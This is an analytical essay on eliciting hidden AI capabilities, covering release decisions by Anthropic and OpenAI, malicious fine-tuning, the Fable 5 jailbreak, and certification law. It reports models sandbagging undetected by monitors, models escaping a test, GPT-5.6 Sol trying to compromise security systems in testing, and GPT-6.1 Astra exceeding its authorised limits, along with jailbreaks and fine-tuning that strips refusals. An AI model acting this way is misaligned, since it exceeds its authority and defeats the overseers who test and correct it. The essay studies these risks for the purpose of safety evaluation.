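For a hosted model with $C=10$ and $L=1{,}000$, the developer should apply the safeguards unless it can bring $p$ below 1%. This standard is demanding because, if $p$ starts at 30%, a search that finds nothing brings it below 1% only if the search would have found about 98% of such capabilities. If the possible loss $L$ were only 20, the limit would be 50%, and requiring the developer to rule the capability out would be excessive.

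If the capability turns out to be absent, the developer has paid for safeguards it did not need, and its customers have put up with them. Anthropic acknowledged that its filters for Opus 4 would block some legitimate requests and use extra computing power, but it expected the blocking to affect only a narrow range of traffic and the extra computing to be moderate. Even if Opus 4 lacked the capability, using the safeguards gave Anthropic a chance to find faults in them before a more dangerous model arrived.

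Anthropic said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that it was below the threshold. That may be hard to justify in practice. Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, had already beaten the average expert on a set of virology questions with images, so the test could no longer help rule out the ability in a newer model. Unless developers keep building harder tests, a precaution they call temporary will become permanent by default.

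For downloadable weights, following the rule means not publishing them. A developer that wants to publish therefore needs much stronger evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability. OpenAI tried to obtain such evidence for gpt-oss.

### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, to see how dangerous someone else could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this *malicious fine-tuning* in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

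OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time. This attacker could collect specialist training data but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. For the test, OpenAI used its own best reinforcement learning methods, which were stronger than most attackers could manage.

The researchers first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. After a little adjustment, it refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology and hacking.

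For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while answering specialist questions. Early tests had shown that it was especially weak at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. Assembling some of the training data took more expertise than a novice would have.

On one set of long written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even though the researchers had trained it for that task.

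To decide whether the fine-tuned gpt-oss was dangerous enough to withhold, OpenAI compared it with a version of o3 that rarely refused, since it had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. In OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one benchmark and did worse on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It scored 3 to 5 points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

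To train the model in hacking, the researchers gave it 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, a command line and web access, and blocked websites that contained solutions. The training made little difference. The fine-tuned model's score on professional-level puzzles was slightly higher, but the gain was within the margin of error and the score remained below o3's. In simulated networks that required a longer sequence of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

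Several other methods, such as having the model generate multiple possible next steps and choose among them, added no more than four percentage points each. The researchers also estimated that an attacker relying only on repeated attempts would need 367 per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That may be practical for someone looking for flaws in downloaded software, but on a live system it would probably attract attention.

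The hacking result is weaker evidence of a missing ability than the biology result. The model often mishandled time limits, gave up too early or had trouble with its tools, and a better scaffold might fix some of these failures. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and that more elaborate ones had helped in other research.

The tests found considerable hidden capability in biology. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field, so OpenAI published the ordinary weights. It kept the fine-tuned versions private.

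OpenAI also argued that publishing gpt-oss would add little danger because other open models were already about as good on most of the biology tests. The researchers did not maliciously fine-tune those other models, so they probably underestimated them, which would make the danger added by gpt-oss look larger than it was. But if each developer releases a model slightly more capable than the last, open models could eventually reach a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend considering the absolute risk as well.

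The test covered attacks using the methods of August 2025, but people can fine-tune the weights with better methods for as long as copies exist. OpenAI had also tried to reduce the model's knowledge of hazardous biology by filtering its original training data and halving some of the biological material. A comparison with o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without the halving, suggested that this step had little effect. OpenAI's decision therefore depended mainly on the model being too weak, a reason that won't apply to a much stronger open model. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach "High".

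### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

A company that keeps a model's weights private can give some customers more of the model's abilities than others. In April 2026, Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected organisations. Anthropic had tested the model on autonomous work and biology, including trials in which people used its help with virology protocols and a catastrophic biological scenario. But the later restrictions on the Mythos line suggest that hacking was the main reason for limiting access. The next version, Mythos 5, was available to vetted American organisations working in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Anthropic seems to have been responding to the model's evident strong performance.

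On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5 together with Claude Fable 5, a public version of the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. The public release therefore depended on those safeguards keeping the model's more dangerous abilities hidden.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to block both models for foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not give details of the concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak.

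An elicited capability affected the release of Claude Fable 5. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way around some of the model's safeguards. With their method, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The researchers probably had not uncovered a significant new capability. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that several, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had not unlocked Mythos-level hacking and had exposed only routine defensive work.

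Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, but it made the right comparison, because a jailbreak matters more if it gives users something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. The comparison doesn't show what the same jailbreak could do on harder tasks, where Fable might have a larger advantage over older models. To find out, a tester would have to run Fable with the jailbreak on tasks that normally only Mythos can solve.

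Anthropic left the model unchanged and trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported method in more than 99% of test cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, evaluated the old and new safeguards, as Jacobs reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day, as Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5*.

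The new filter also blocks more requests for harmless programming help. It passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. The filter may therefore do very little to stop users from finding those flaws unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request. It is more useful if the same jailbreak would have given users abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

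Before the launch, Anthropic, government bodies and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. They found no *universal jailbreak*, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. Within three days of the launch, however, the government learned of a narrower jailbreak. This supports longer testing with more people, but it is also a reason not to treat every new jailbreak as an emergency. Anthropic argued that no company could keep an advanced model on the market if each isolated jailbreak led to its withdrawal.

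If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak unlocked little, the suspension was a false alarm that left public customers without Fable for nearly three weeks. The government may have had information that it didn't share, and it acted before anyone had published the comparison with other models. But a quick test of a few older models could have shown whether the finding justified switching off the service. Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, so that the response can match the danger.

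### GPT-6 Astra: from warning to release

GPT-6 Astra gave OpenAI a harder problem because later tests confirmed an ability that the company could not at first rule out. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after internal tests over the previous few days and expert assessments, it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking.

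A model meets OpenAI's definition of "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also meets the definition if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

The August announcement was a preliminary warning, and OpenAI had not yet placed Astra at that level. OpenAI still paused internal work with the model wherever that work didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of the weights, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training and tests. These measures affected OpenAI's researchers several weeks before the public could use the model.

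On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a significant number of research projects involving Astra or hacking were still waiting to meet the new standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the delay to both the early evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face breach, in which other OpenAI models had escaped from a test, so findings about Astra's capabilities explain only part of it.

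By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to place Astra at "Critical". Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. So it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control of the software much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far fewer tokens, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

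OpenAI also had experts direct Astra in attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system. When the browser opened a file Astra had written, the attack escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. These attacks are more convincing evidence than a benchmark score because they worked on protected systems and used previously unknown flaws.

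These tests involved tools and expert supervision, but Astra's ability doesn't seem to have depended on finding one unusual prompt. OpenAI says its published benchmark results come from Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work, not the standard product. As with Fable, the capability is plainly impressive without safeguards, but they would hide much of it from ordinary customers because the standard product blocks some of the work.

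OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. The public version could help with defensive tasks such as checking code for weaknesses but blocked the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers had access to the advanced functions first, and wider access for defenders was to follow.

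Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on filters and monitoring to catch what the model failed to refuse, and set stricter limits on accounts it considered risky. It expected these measures to interrupt some legitimate work, including long-running tasks unrelated to security.

The early precautions for Astra turned out to be justified, but one case doesn't show how often such warnings will be right. With both Opus 4 and Astra, the companies acted after seeing large improvements on relevant tasks. A developer that issued the same warning for every new model would be right much less often, and its staff and customers would have less reason to accept the precautions.

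OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade the systems that monitor its reasoning, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection. This makes future decisions harder, because if a similar model scored low, OpenAI would have weaker grounds for ruling out the ability to write working exploits. It doesn't cast doubt on the "Critical" finding, since a model can't write a working exploit by underperforming.

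### GPT-6.1 Astra: a problem of behaviour

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its dangerous abilities, but shelved the public release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026. OpenAI held the model back because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

This is a finding about propensity. A test for "Critical" hacking ability measures whether a model can break into a protected system when told to, while a test of authorised scope measures whether it would try to without being asked. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

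After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built tests to measure whether the first Astra would try to compromise the surrounding security systems instead of solving very difficult hacking tasks. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that imitated the original benchmark. Astra never did, although it was the more capable hacker. In a separate simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks from OpenAI's own staff, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by Sol.

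These results helped OpenAI argue that it could release a "Critical" model safely. They don't show that Astra would behave equally well everywhere, since it may have recognised that the tempting targets were part of a test. The simulated programming tasks are more reassuring on this point because they came from real work. Astra was still flagged on some of them, though less often, so its behaviour wasn't perfect.

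Restricting access is a good response to a dangerous ability because it keeps the model away from malicious users. It helps much less when a model exceeds its authority, since that can happen while a trustworthy customer is using it for ordinary work. Monitoring may catch some of these cases, and isolation can limit the damage, but the developer's best remedy is to change the model's behaviour through further training. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra gave OpenAI time to try this. More elicitation of the model's hacking skills would not have resolved the concern that led OpenAI to shelve it.

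### The range of responses

The right response to a capability finding depends on what the developer can still control. Safeguards and limited access suit a hosted model, while a delay is useful only if the developer uses the time. For an open model, the decision is whether to publish the weights. No developer in these cases canceled an open release because of a hidden capability. The only withheld weights in the table are those of test models that OpenAI deliberately made dangerous.

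| Response | Example | Finding behind it | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release | It could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, and other models had escaped from a test | Research and legitimate users had to wait |
| Limited access | Anthropic restricted Mythos models; OpenAI restricted Astra's advanced hacking functions | Strong performance | Defenders without approval could not use the full ability |
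| Added safeguards | Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 and added a filter to Fable 5 | Opus 4 was too close to a threshold; outside researchers found a jailbreak in Fable 5 | Filters block some harmless requests and may miss new jailbreaks |
| Withheld weights | OpenAI kept the maliciously fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss private | Training had removed refusals and improved biology skills | Others can still fine-tune the published weights |
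| No change | Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2; OpenAI published the ordinary gpt-oss weights | The companies judged both models to be below the relevant thresholds | If the judgment was wrong, Anthropic could add safeguards later, but OpenAI could not recall the weights |

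## What the law requires and what a certificate can attest

Apart from the US government's order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, AI companies made all of these release decisions themselves. The European Union and three American states have now given them legal duties. A duty to test requires a developer to find out what its model can do. A duty to disclose requires it to publish its safety policy or its results, and a duty to be audited requires it to let an outsider check whether it has followed the rules. Only the European rules set a standard for how hard testers must look for a hidden capability.

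### The European duty to test

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on companies that provide general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, a category for the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet these obligations. A company that signs the Code must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It identifies the risks and analyses each one, partly by testing the model. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria and risk levels it has already described and justified (Measure 4.1). If they aren't acceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment (Measure 4.2).

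Appendix 3.2 sets the standard for elicitation. As the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it, testers must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match what potential attackers could do and how the company expects people to use the model. Examples include better prompts, tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning and more computation per answer.

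A company that tested Model M only with plain prompts and reported 4% would therefore fall short of the Code. The relevant score would probably be 38% for a hosted product without fine-tuning and 61% for downloadable weights. The Code also directs signatories to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, what software others may build the model into and how much computing power will be available when it runs, so a developer can't ignore a scaffold just because customers would have to supply it.

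The Code leaves companies some room to avoid a thorough search. They set their own risk levels, so a company could elicit M's abilities very well and then justify a threshold of 70%. The lighter tests they must run throughout a model's life also don't have to meet the elicitation standard. If a weak test misses a new ability, the company may see no reason to start a full assessment.

The rules on outside testing have another weakness. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, Appendix 3.5 requires independent evaluators unless a company can't find a qualified one or shows that its model is "similarly safe" to a model that already complies. Part of the evidence for similarity is comparable performance on benchmarks. But two models with the same benchmark scores can have very different hidden capabilities, so the second exemption could let a model skip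 outside testing when it has capabilities the benchmarks didn't reveal.

### Legal standing and enforcement

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a provider can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. A company that hasn't signed is not bound by Appendix 3.2, but the Act still requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks. For signatories, the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

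The obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026 and let it request information, obtain access to a model and have a model recalled. Access is probably the most useful of these for finding hidden capabilities, since the Commission's experts could try a prompt or scaffold that the company had missed. A recall could not remove copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

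How well the Commission uses these powers depends on its staff. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting in 2025 supported expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people. They also complained that nobody at the AI Office, the body that supervises these models, was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. Without such a person, the office would struggle to tell whether a company's elicitation was still state of the art.

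### The American laws

California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it, according to the summary of existing law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 53 doesn't prescribe how to elicit a model's capabilities, but it gives legal force to some of the promises in company policies. If a developer's framework promises fine-tuning and its testers skip it, the developer has probably broken the law. The duty to comply doesn't cover elicitation if the framework promises nothing about it.

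According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same core template. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that laws of this type generally require developers to assess risks as well as disclose them. They therefore involve some testing, but the developer chooses the tests.

Illinois's SB 315 also follows the template and adds a mandatory audit. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The framework must cover, among other subjects, third-party evaluations and the risks of using a model inside the company. Before deploying a new or substantially modified model, the developer must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, according to LegiScan's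 *IL SB0315* (2026).

The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the Act and whether its internal controls are adequate for compliance. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety, which would help it recognise a poor test, but the Act requires an opinion on compliance, not a new measurement of the model.

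Suppose M's developer promises in its framework to test M with plain prompts. Its testers do so, record 4% and publish a summary. An auditor could find that the developer had kept its promise, although M can do much more. If the developer had promised to match the methods of realistic attackers, the auditor would have to ask why nobody tried better prompts and tools. How useful an audit is for finding hidden capabilities therefore depends largely on what the developer promised beforehand.

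California's governor signed two further laws on 9 September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for recognising expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Applicants must describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

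From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. Such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so a stand-alone test of M's hazardous skills would probably fall outside the definition. The auditor must describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gap in the evidence or access it received. This rule would also suit a capability test well. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead if their report addresses the same subjects.

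| Law | Duty on the developer | Who sets the standard for elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, if the company follows the Code | Test before release, report to the AI Office, and use outside evaluators unless exempt | The Code, which requires the state of the art |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | The developer |
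| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as SB 53, with a yearly audit | The developer |
| California SB 813 | None | Recognised auditors propose their own methods |
| California AB 1405 | None, since the duties fall on auditors | Nobody, though auditors must follow suitable industry standards where these exist |

The two newest laws may matter more for the later legislation they make possible. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws lay the groundwork for audit requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Her prediction may be right about legislation, but Illinois developers don't face their first compulsory audit until 2028.

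### What a certifier could truthfully state

None of these laws creates a certificate for what a model can or can't do. California requires its agency to state publicly that setting criteria for auditors is not an endorsement of any AI system. A customer, an insurer or a regulator might still want such a certificate, and an independent laboratory could issue one.

For M, an honest certificate might read as follows. The details are invented.

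> From 5 to 30 October 2026, this laboratory tested version 1.3 of M on 100 hazardous tasks that neither the developer nor the laboratory had used to improve M's results. The developer supplied a version that does not refuse. Four testers spent 600 hours and $40,000 looking for better prompts, tools and scaffolds. They could read M's reasoning but could not fine-tune M or examine its weights. With the best method they found, M solved 38 tasks (95% confidence interval: 29% to 48%). The scaffold or the time limit may have caused 12 of the failures. This result does not apply to fine-tuned versions of M, and people with more time, money or access may obtain a higher score.

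Each detail could change how a reader interprets the score. Without knowing the hours, money and access, for example, a reader can't tell whether 38% came from a month's work or an afternoon's. The 12 doubtful failures matter because counting them as successes could raise M's score to the developer's 50% threshold.

A developer would probably prefer a shorter certificate: "M lacks the capability to carry out these hazardous tasks." This is literally false because M solved 38 of them. The developer might mean that M stays below the 50% threshold, but that holds only for the methods the laboratory tried. After fine-tuning, M solves 61% of the tasks. On 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval would be 51% to 70%, entirely above the threshold.

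The shorter version claims more than any test could establish. In the earlier notation, $E(B)$ is the success rate of the best method that someone with budget $B$ could use. When a laboratory tries a method $m$ within that budget and measures its success rate, it learns that

$$E(B)\ge p(m)$$

This is only a lower bound. If a certificate also includes a safety margin for better methods, the certifier should label the margin as a forecast and explain where it came from.

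A laboratory can therefore be much more definite about an ability it has found than about one it hasn't. Anyone with the same weights, training data and tasks can check the statement "M solved 61 of 100 tasks after fine-tuning". The statement "We found no method that solved more than 38" is also factual, but how much it shows about M's limits depends on how good the search was.

Even a truthful certificate can mislead if someone uses it for the wrong decision. Suppose M's developer got the certificate above and then published the weights. Every statement in the certificate would still be true, but downloaders could fine-tune M, which the laboratory could not try. The certificate should therefore name the form of release it supports, which here is only a hosted product. If the developer also relies on its safeguards, it needs a second statement based on tests of the actual product.

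### Why a certificate goes out of date

M's weights may stay the same for years while people learn to get more out of them. Let $K_t$ be the set of methods that people know about at time $t$, and let $c_t(m)$ be what a method costs at that time. The elicited capability then depends on the date as well as the budget:

$$E_t(B)=\max_{m\in K_t:\ c_t(m)\le B} p(m)$$

People invent new scaffolds and share better prompts, which enlarges $K_t$. Computing becomes cheaper, which lowers the cost. Someone with $10,000 can't afford a method that costs $80,000 today, but can in three years if its price halves every year. $E_t(B)$ therefore tends to rise even if attackers never become richer, and it rises faster if they do or if a better-funded group takes an interest in M.

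A change in access can have a larger and more sudden effect. If M's developer starts selling fine-tuning to customers, the relevant score rises from 38% to 61% on the day the service opens. The laboratory's certificate was accurate, but it no longer describes what customers can do with the model.

The AI Security Institute suggests retesting after a significant change to the system, such as a model update, a new tool, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once), or the opening of a fine-tuning service. It also suggests retesting when developments outside the company let users elicit new abilities. For a certificate, it would make sense to retest as well after a successful jailbreak or other finding by outsiders that exceeds the certified result, or after a serious incident involving the model or a similar one.

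The EU Code requires companies to define trigger points for their lighter tests, which can depend on time, training computation, user access, the computing power available for each answer, or the model's tools and permissions. Companies must also review their whole safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate. Such reasons include serious incidents, near misses and weakening safeguards. METR (2025) has drafted a sample framework, based on the Code, that combines trigger points with state-of-the-art elicitation and safety margins.

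Not every event calls for a full retest. If the developer adds a web browser to M, the laboratory can first rerun the tasks that M failed and see whether the browser helps. If the only change is a new filter, M's underlying capability is the same, so only the statement about safeguards needs updating. If a new scaffold greatly improves other models, the laboratory has good reason to try it on M, even if nobody has yet used it for a hazardous task.

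A certificate also needs an expiry date, because outsiders may improve their methods gradually, without any event that the laboratory would notice. Let $T$ be the capability threshold, $\hat E$ the certified score and $r$ the rate at which outsiders usually improve on such scores. The time until the score reaches the threshold is roughly

$$t=\frac{T-\hat E}{r}$$

For M, the gap is 12 percentage points. If outsiders raised the scores of similar models by 2 points a month, the certificate should last no longer than six months. A cautious laboratory would start from 48%, the top of the confidence interval, which would limit the certificate to one month. With 1,000 test tasks instead of 100, the top of the interval would fall to about 41%, and the certificate could last four and a half months. Real progress is unlikely to be this steady, so the formula is more useful for ruling out long certificates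 than for choosing an exact expiry date.

An expiry date has little effect once the weights are public, because the developer can't withdraw M when the certificate lapses. A certifier asked to support an open release should therefore estimate how much methods might improve over several years, and decline if it has no good basis for the estimate.

### How much access an evaluator needs

A laboratory can attest only to what it was able to test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators and distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

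| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Evaluators submit prompts and read the outputs and reasoning. They can use a helpful-only version and switch off filters. | Basic facts about training data and tools, the company's assertions about its own tests, and details of its safeguards | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, change how it samples tokens and see the probabilities it assigns. | More detail on settings and on how the company ran its tests | Significant increases in capability |
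| AL3 | Evaluators can also examine and change the model's internal activity, and fine-tune it in ways of their own design. | Full internal reports, transcripts and details of the training data | Very large increases in capability, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

The difference between AL1 and AL2 matters for M because a laboratory with AL1 couldn't fine-tune the model. It could find the 38% but not the 61%, and it would lack the method that worked best in the experiments on locked models. AL1 is a reasonable basis for certifying a hosted product that users can't fine-tune, provided the weights are secure. A certificate for an open release needs at least AL2. Charnock and colleagues report that the AI Evaluator Forum similarly recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access whenever users can fine-tune the model.

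Charnock and colleagues believe that the three levels correspond to the Code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, though they accept that the Code leaves room for other interpretations. They think companies could already provide AL2 and that it is unlikely to create significant security risks. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried the deepest kind of access on a closed model.

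The Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most model evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues include at least that much even in AL1. In practice, outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is enough time to run existing tests but rarely enough to build a scaffold or repeat a failed experiment. Over a longer period, however, the developer may keep changing the model while the evaluators work. The laboratory should compare the version it tested with the one the company releases, and rerun some of its tasks if they differ.

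Deeper access can save evaluators some time. If they can see the probability a model assigns to each answer, they don't have to estimate it from hundreds of samples. But Charnock and colleagues don't think one kind of access can replace another. Extensive documentation won't help evaluators who have no time to read it, and a full description of the training data may not reveal a hidden trigger that examining the model's internals could find.

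### Apollo Research and embedded evaluators

In May, Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that studies deception by AI models, argued that outside evaluators need to examine a model's internals, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

Apollo Research accepts that developers know their own training runs far better than outsiders can. But it thinks studying how a model comes to deceive requires skills that are not central to building products. An outside group could develop those skills once and use them at several companies. Apollo adds that this works only if such reviews become normal, since one cooperative developer can't support a team of specialists.

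These arguments also support *embedded* evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for months instead of receiving a finished model shortly before its release. They could follow a model through training and notice when an ability first appeared. They could also read the failed attempts behind a low score and check whether customers received the version named in the certificate. Sensitive material could stay on the company's computers.

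In the search for hidden capabilities, an embedded evaluator's main advantage would be time. The evaluator could keep trying new scaffolds after the release and report when the certificate no longer held. Negative results still wouldn't be conclusive, and an evaluator who spends a year among a company's staff may become reluctant to delay their work. A contract that lets the evaluator publish conclusions without the company's approval would help, as would a fixed term after which someone else takes over.

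### Objections to certification

A month of expert testing would be a minor expense for a company like OpenAI but could be too much for a small one. The rules partly account for this difference. Illinois requires audits only of large frontier developers, and the EU Code gives smaller companies simpler ways to comply. The Code's lead drafters expected its systemic-risk rules to cover only 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the computing threshold. Under SB 813, California's agency must also accept, where practicable, reports companies have already prepared under similar requirements.

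Exempting companies by size has a serious drawback, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company publishes it. Basing the amount of testing on the model would be better. A cheap set of questions can show that many small models are far below any threshold, while a model close to a threshold needs a thorough search for hidden capabilities, whoever made it. A developer that can't afford that search can offer the model only as a hosted service with strong safeguards, or use a shared public testing service.

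Developers also worry, reasonably, about trade secrets. The probabilities that a model assigns to its outputs can reveal its size and parts of its design, according to Charnock and colleagues, and an evaluator who works for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine technical ways to protect a model during remote evaluations. Evaluators can, for example, send requests to a model that never leaves the company's computers, or do the most sensitive work on the company's premises. Confidentiality agreements and records of every action reduce the risk further. Apollo answers that an outsider can inspect the sensitive material and publish only the conclusion.

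Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the privacy tools are still too slow or awkward for routine use with large models, and that supervising evaluators takes up company staff time. But these problems mostly affect AL3, so secrecy is a weak reason for refusing a laboratory a helpful-only version and four weeks to test it.

Making evaluators independent is harder, because the company under review usually pays them. SB 813 allows payment at market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. Under AB 1405, auditors can't assess their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They also can't assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at that company in the previous 12 months. These rules address the most obvious conflicts, but auditors still want to be hired again next year, which might lead them to accept a weak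 search or describe a bad result gently. A regulator could reduce that pressure by choosing the auditor and charging the company for the work.

Evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money. A company might give generous access to a friendly laboratory and very little to a critical one. AB 1405's rule on reporting gaps in access is a good response, because it lets readers see what the company withheld. The rule would be stronger if the company also had to list every outside evaluation it commissioned. Otherwise, it could hire three laboratories and publish only the most favourable certificate.

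If developers know the test, they may train their models to do well on it, or to do badly if it tests dangerous skills. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators therefore have secrets to protect too, such as tasks they have held back from developers. Keeping these tasks secret is difficult with a closed model, because when an evaluator submits them through the company's interface, they pass through the company's computers, where someone could copy them. Bucknall and colleagues argue that an effective evaluation has to protect the privacy of both sides.

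A laboratory can also write new tasks for each certificate and retire the old ones, much as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills. Fine-tuning M on a few correct demonstrations is a further check, because it may restore the ability if the developer has merely trained M to fail on a certain kind of question. If M still fails, the developer may have removed the ability, which a safety rule should encourage.

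The most important objection is that a certificate can give false assurance. A customer may read "tested by an independent laboratory" as "safe". O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Even a conscientious laboratory could then certify a low score that means very little. A company might also relax its own testing once it has a certificate. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but don't replace it, and that the field of third-party assessors is still young.

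Careful wording reduces this danger, but it can't make people read past the first line, so the certificate's title could state the most important limit, for example "Test of M without fine-tuning, valid until 30 April 2027". The certifier could also refuse to issue a certificate when the score is close to the threshold or when the model shows signs of recognising the test. The law can also limit what a developer gains from a favourable result. In a California lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so the developer would still have to answer evidence that its testers should have tested more thoroughly.
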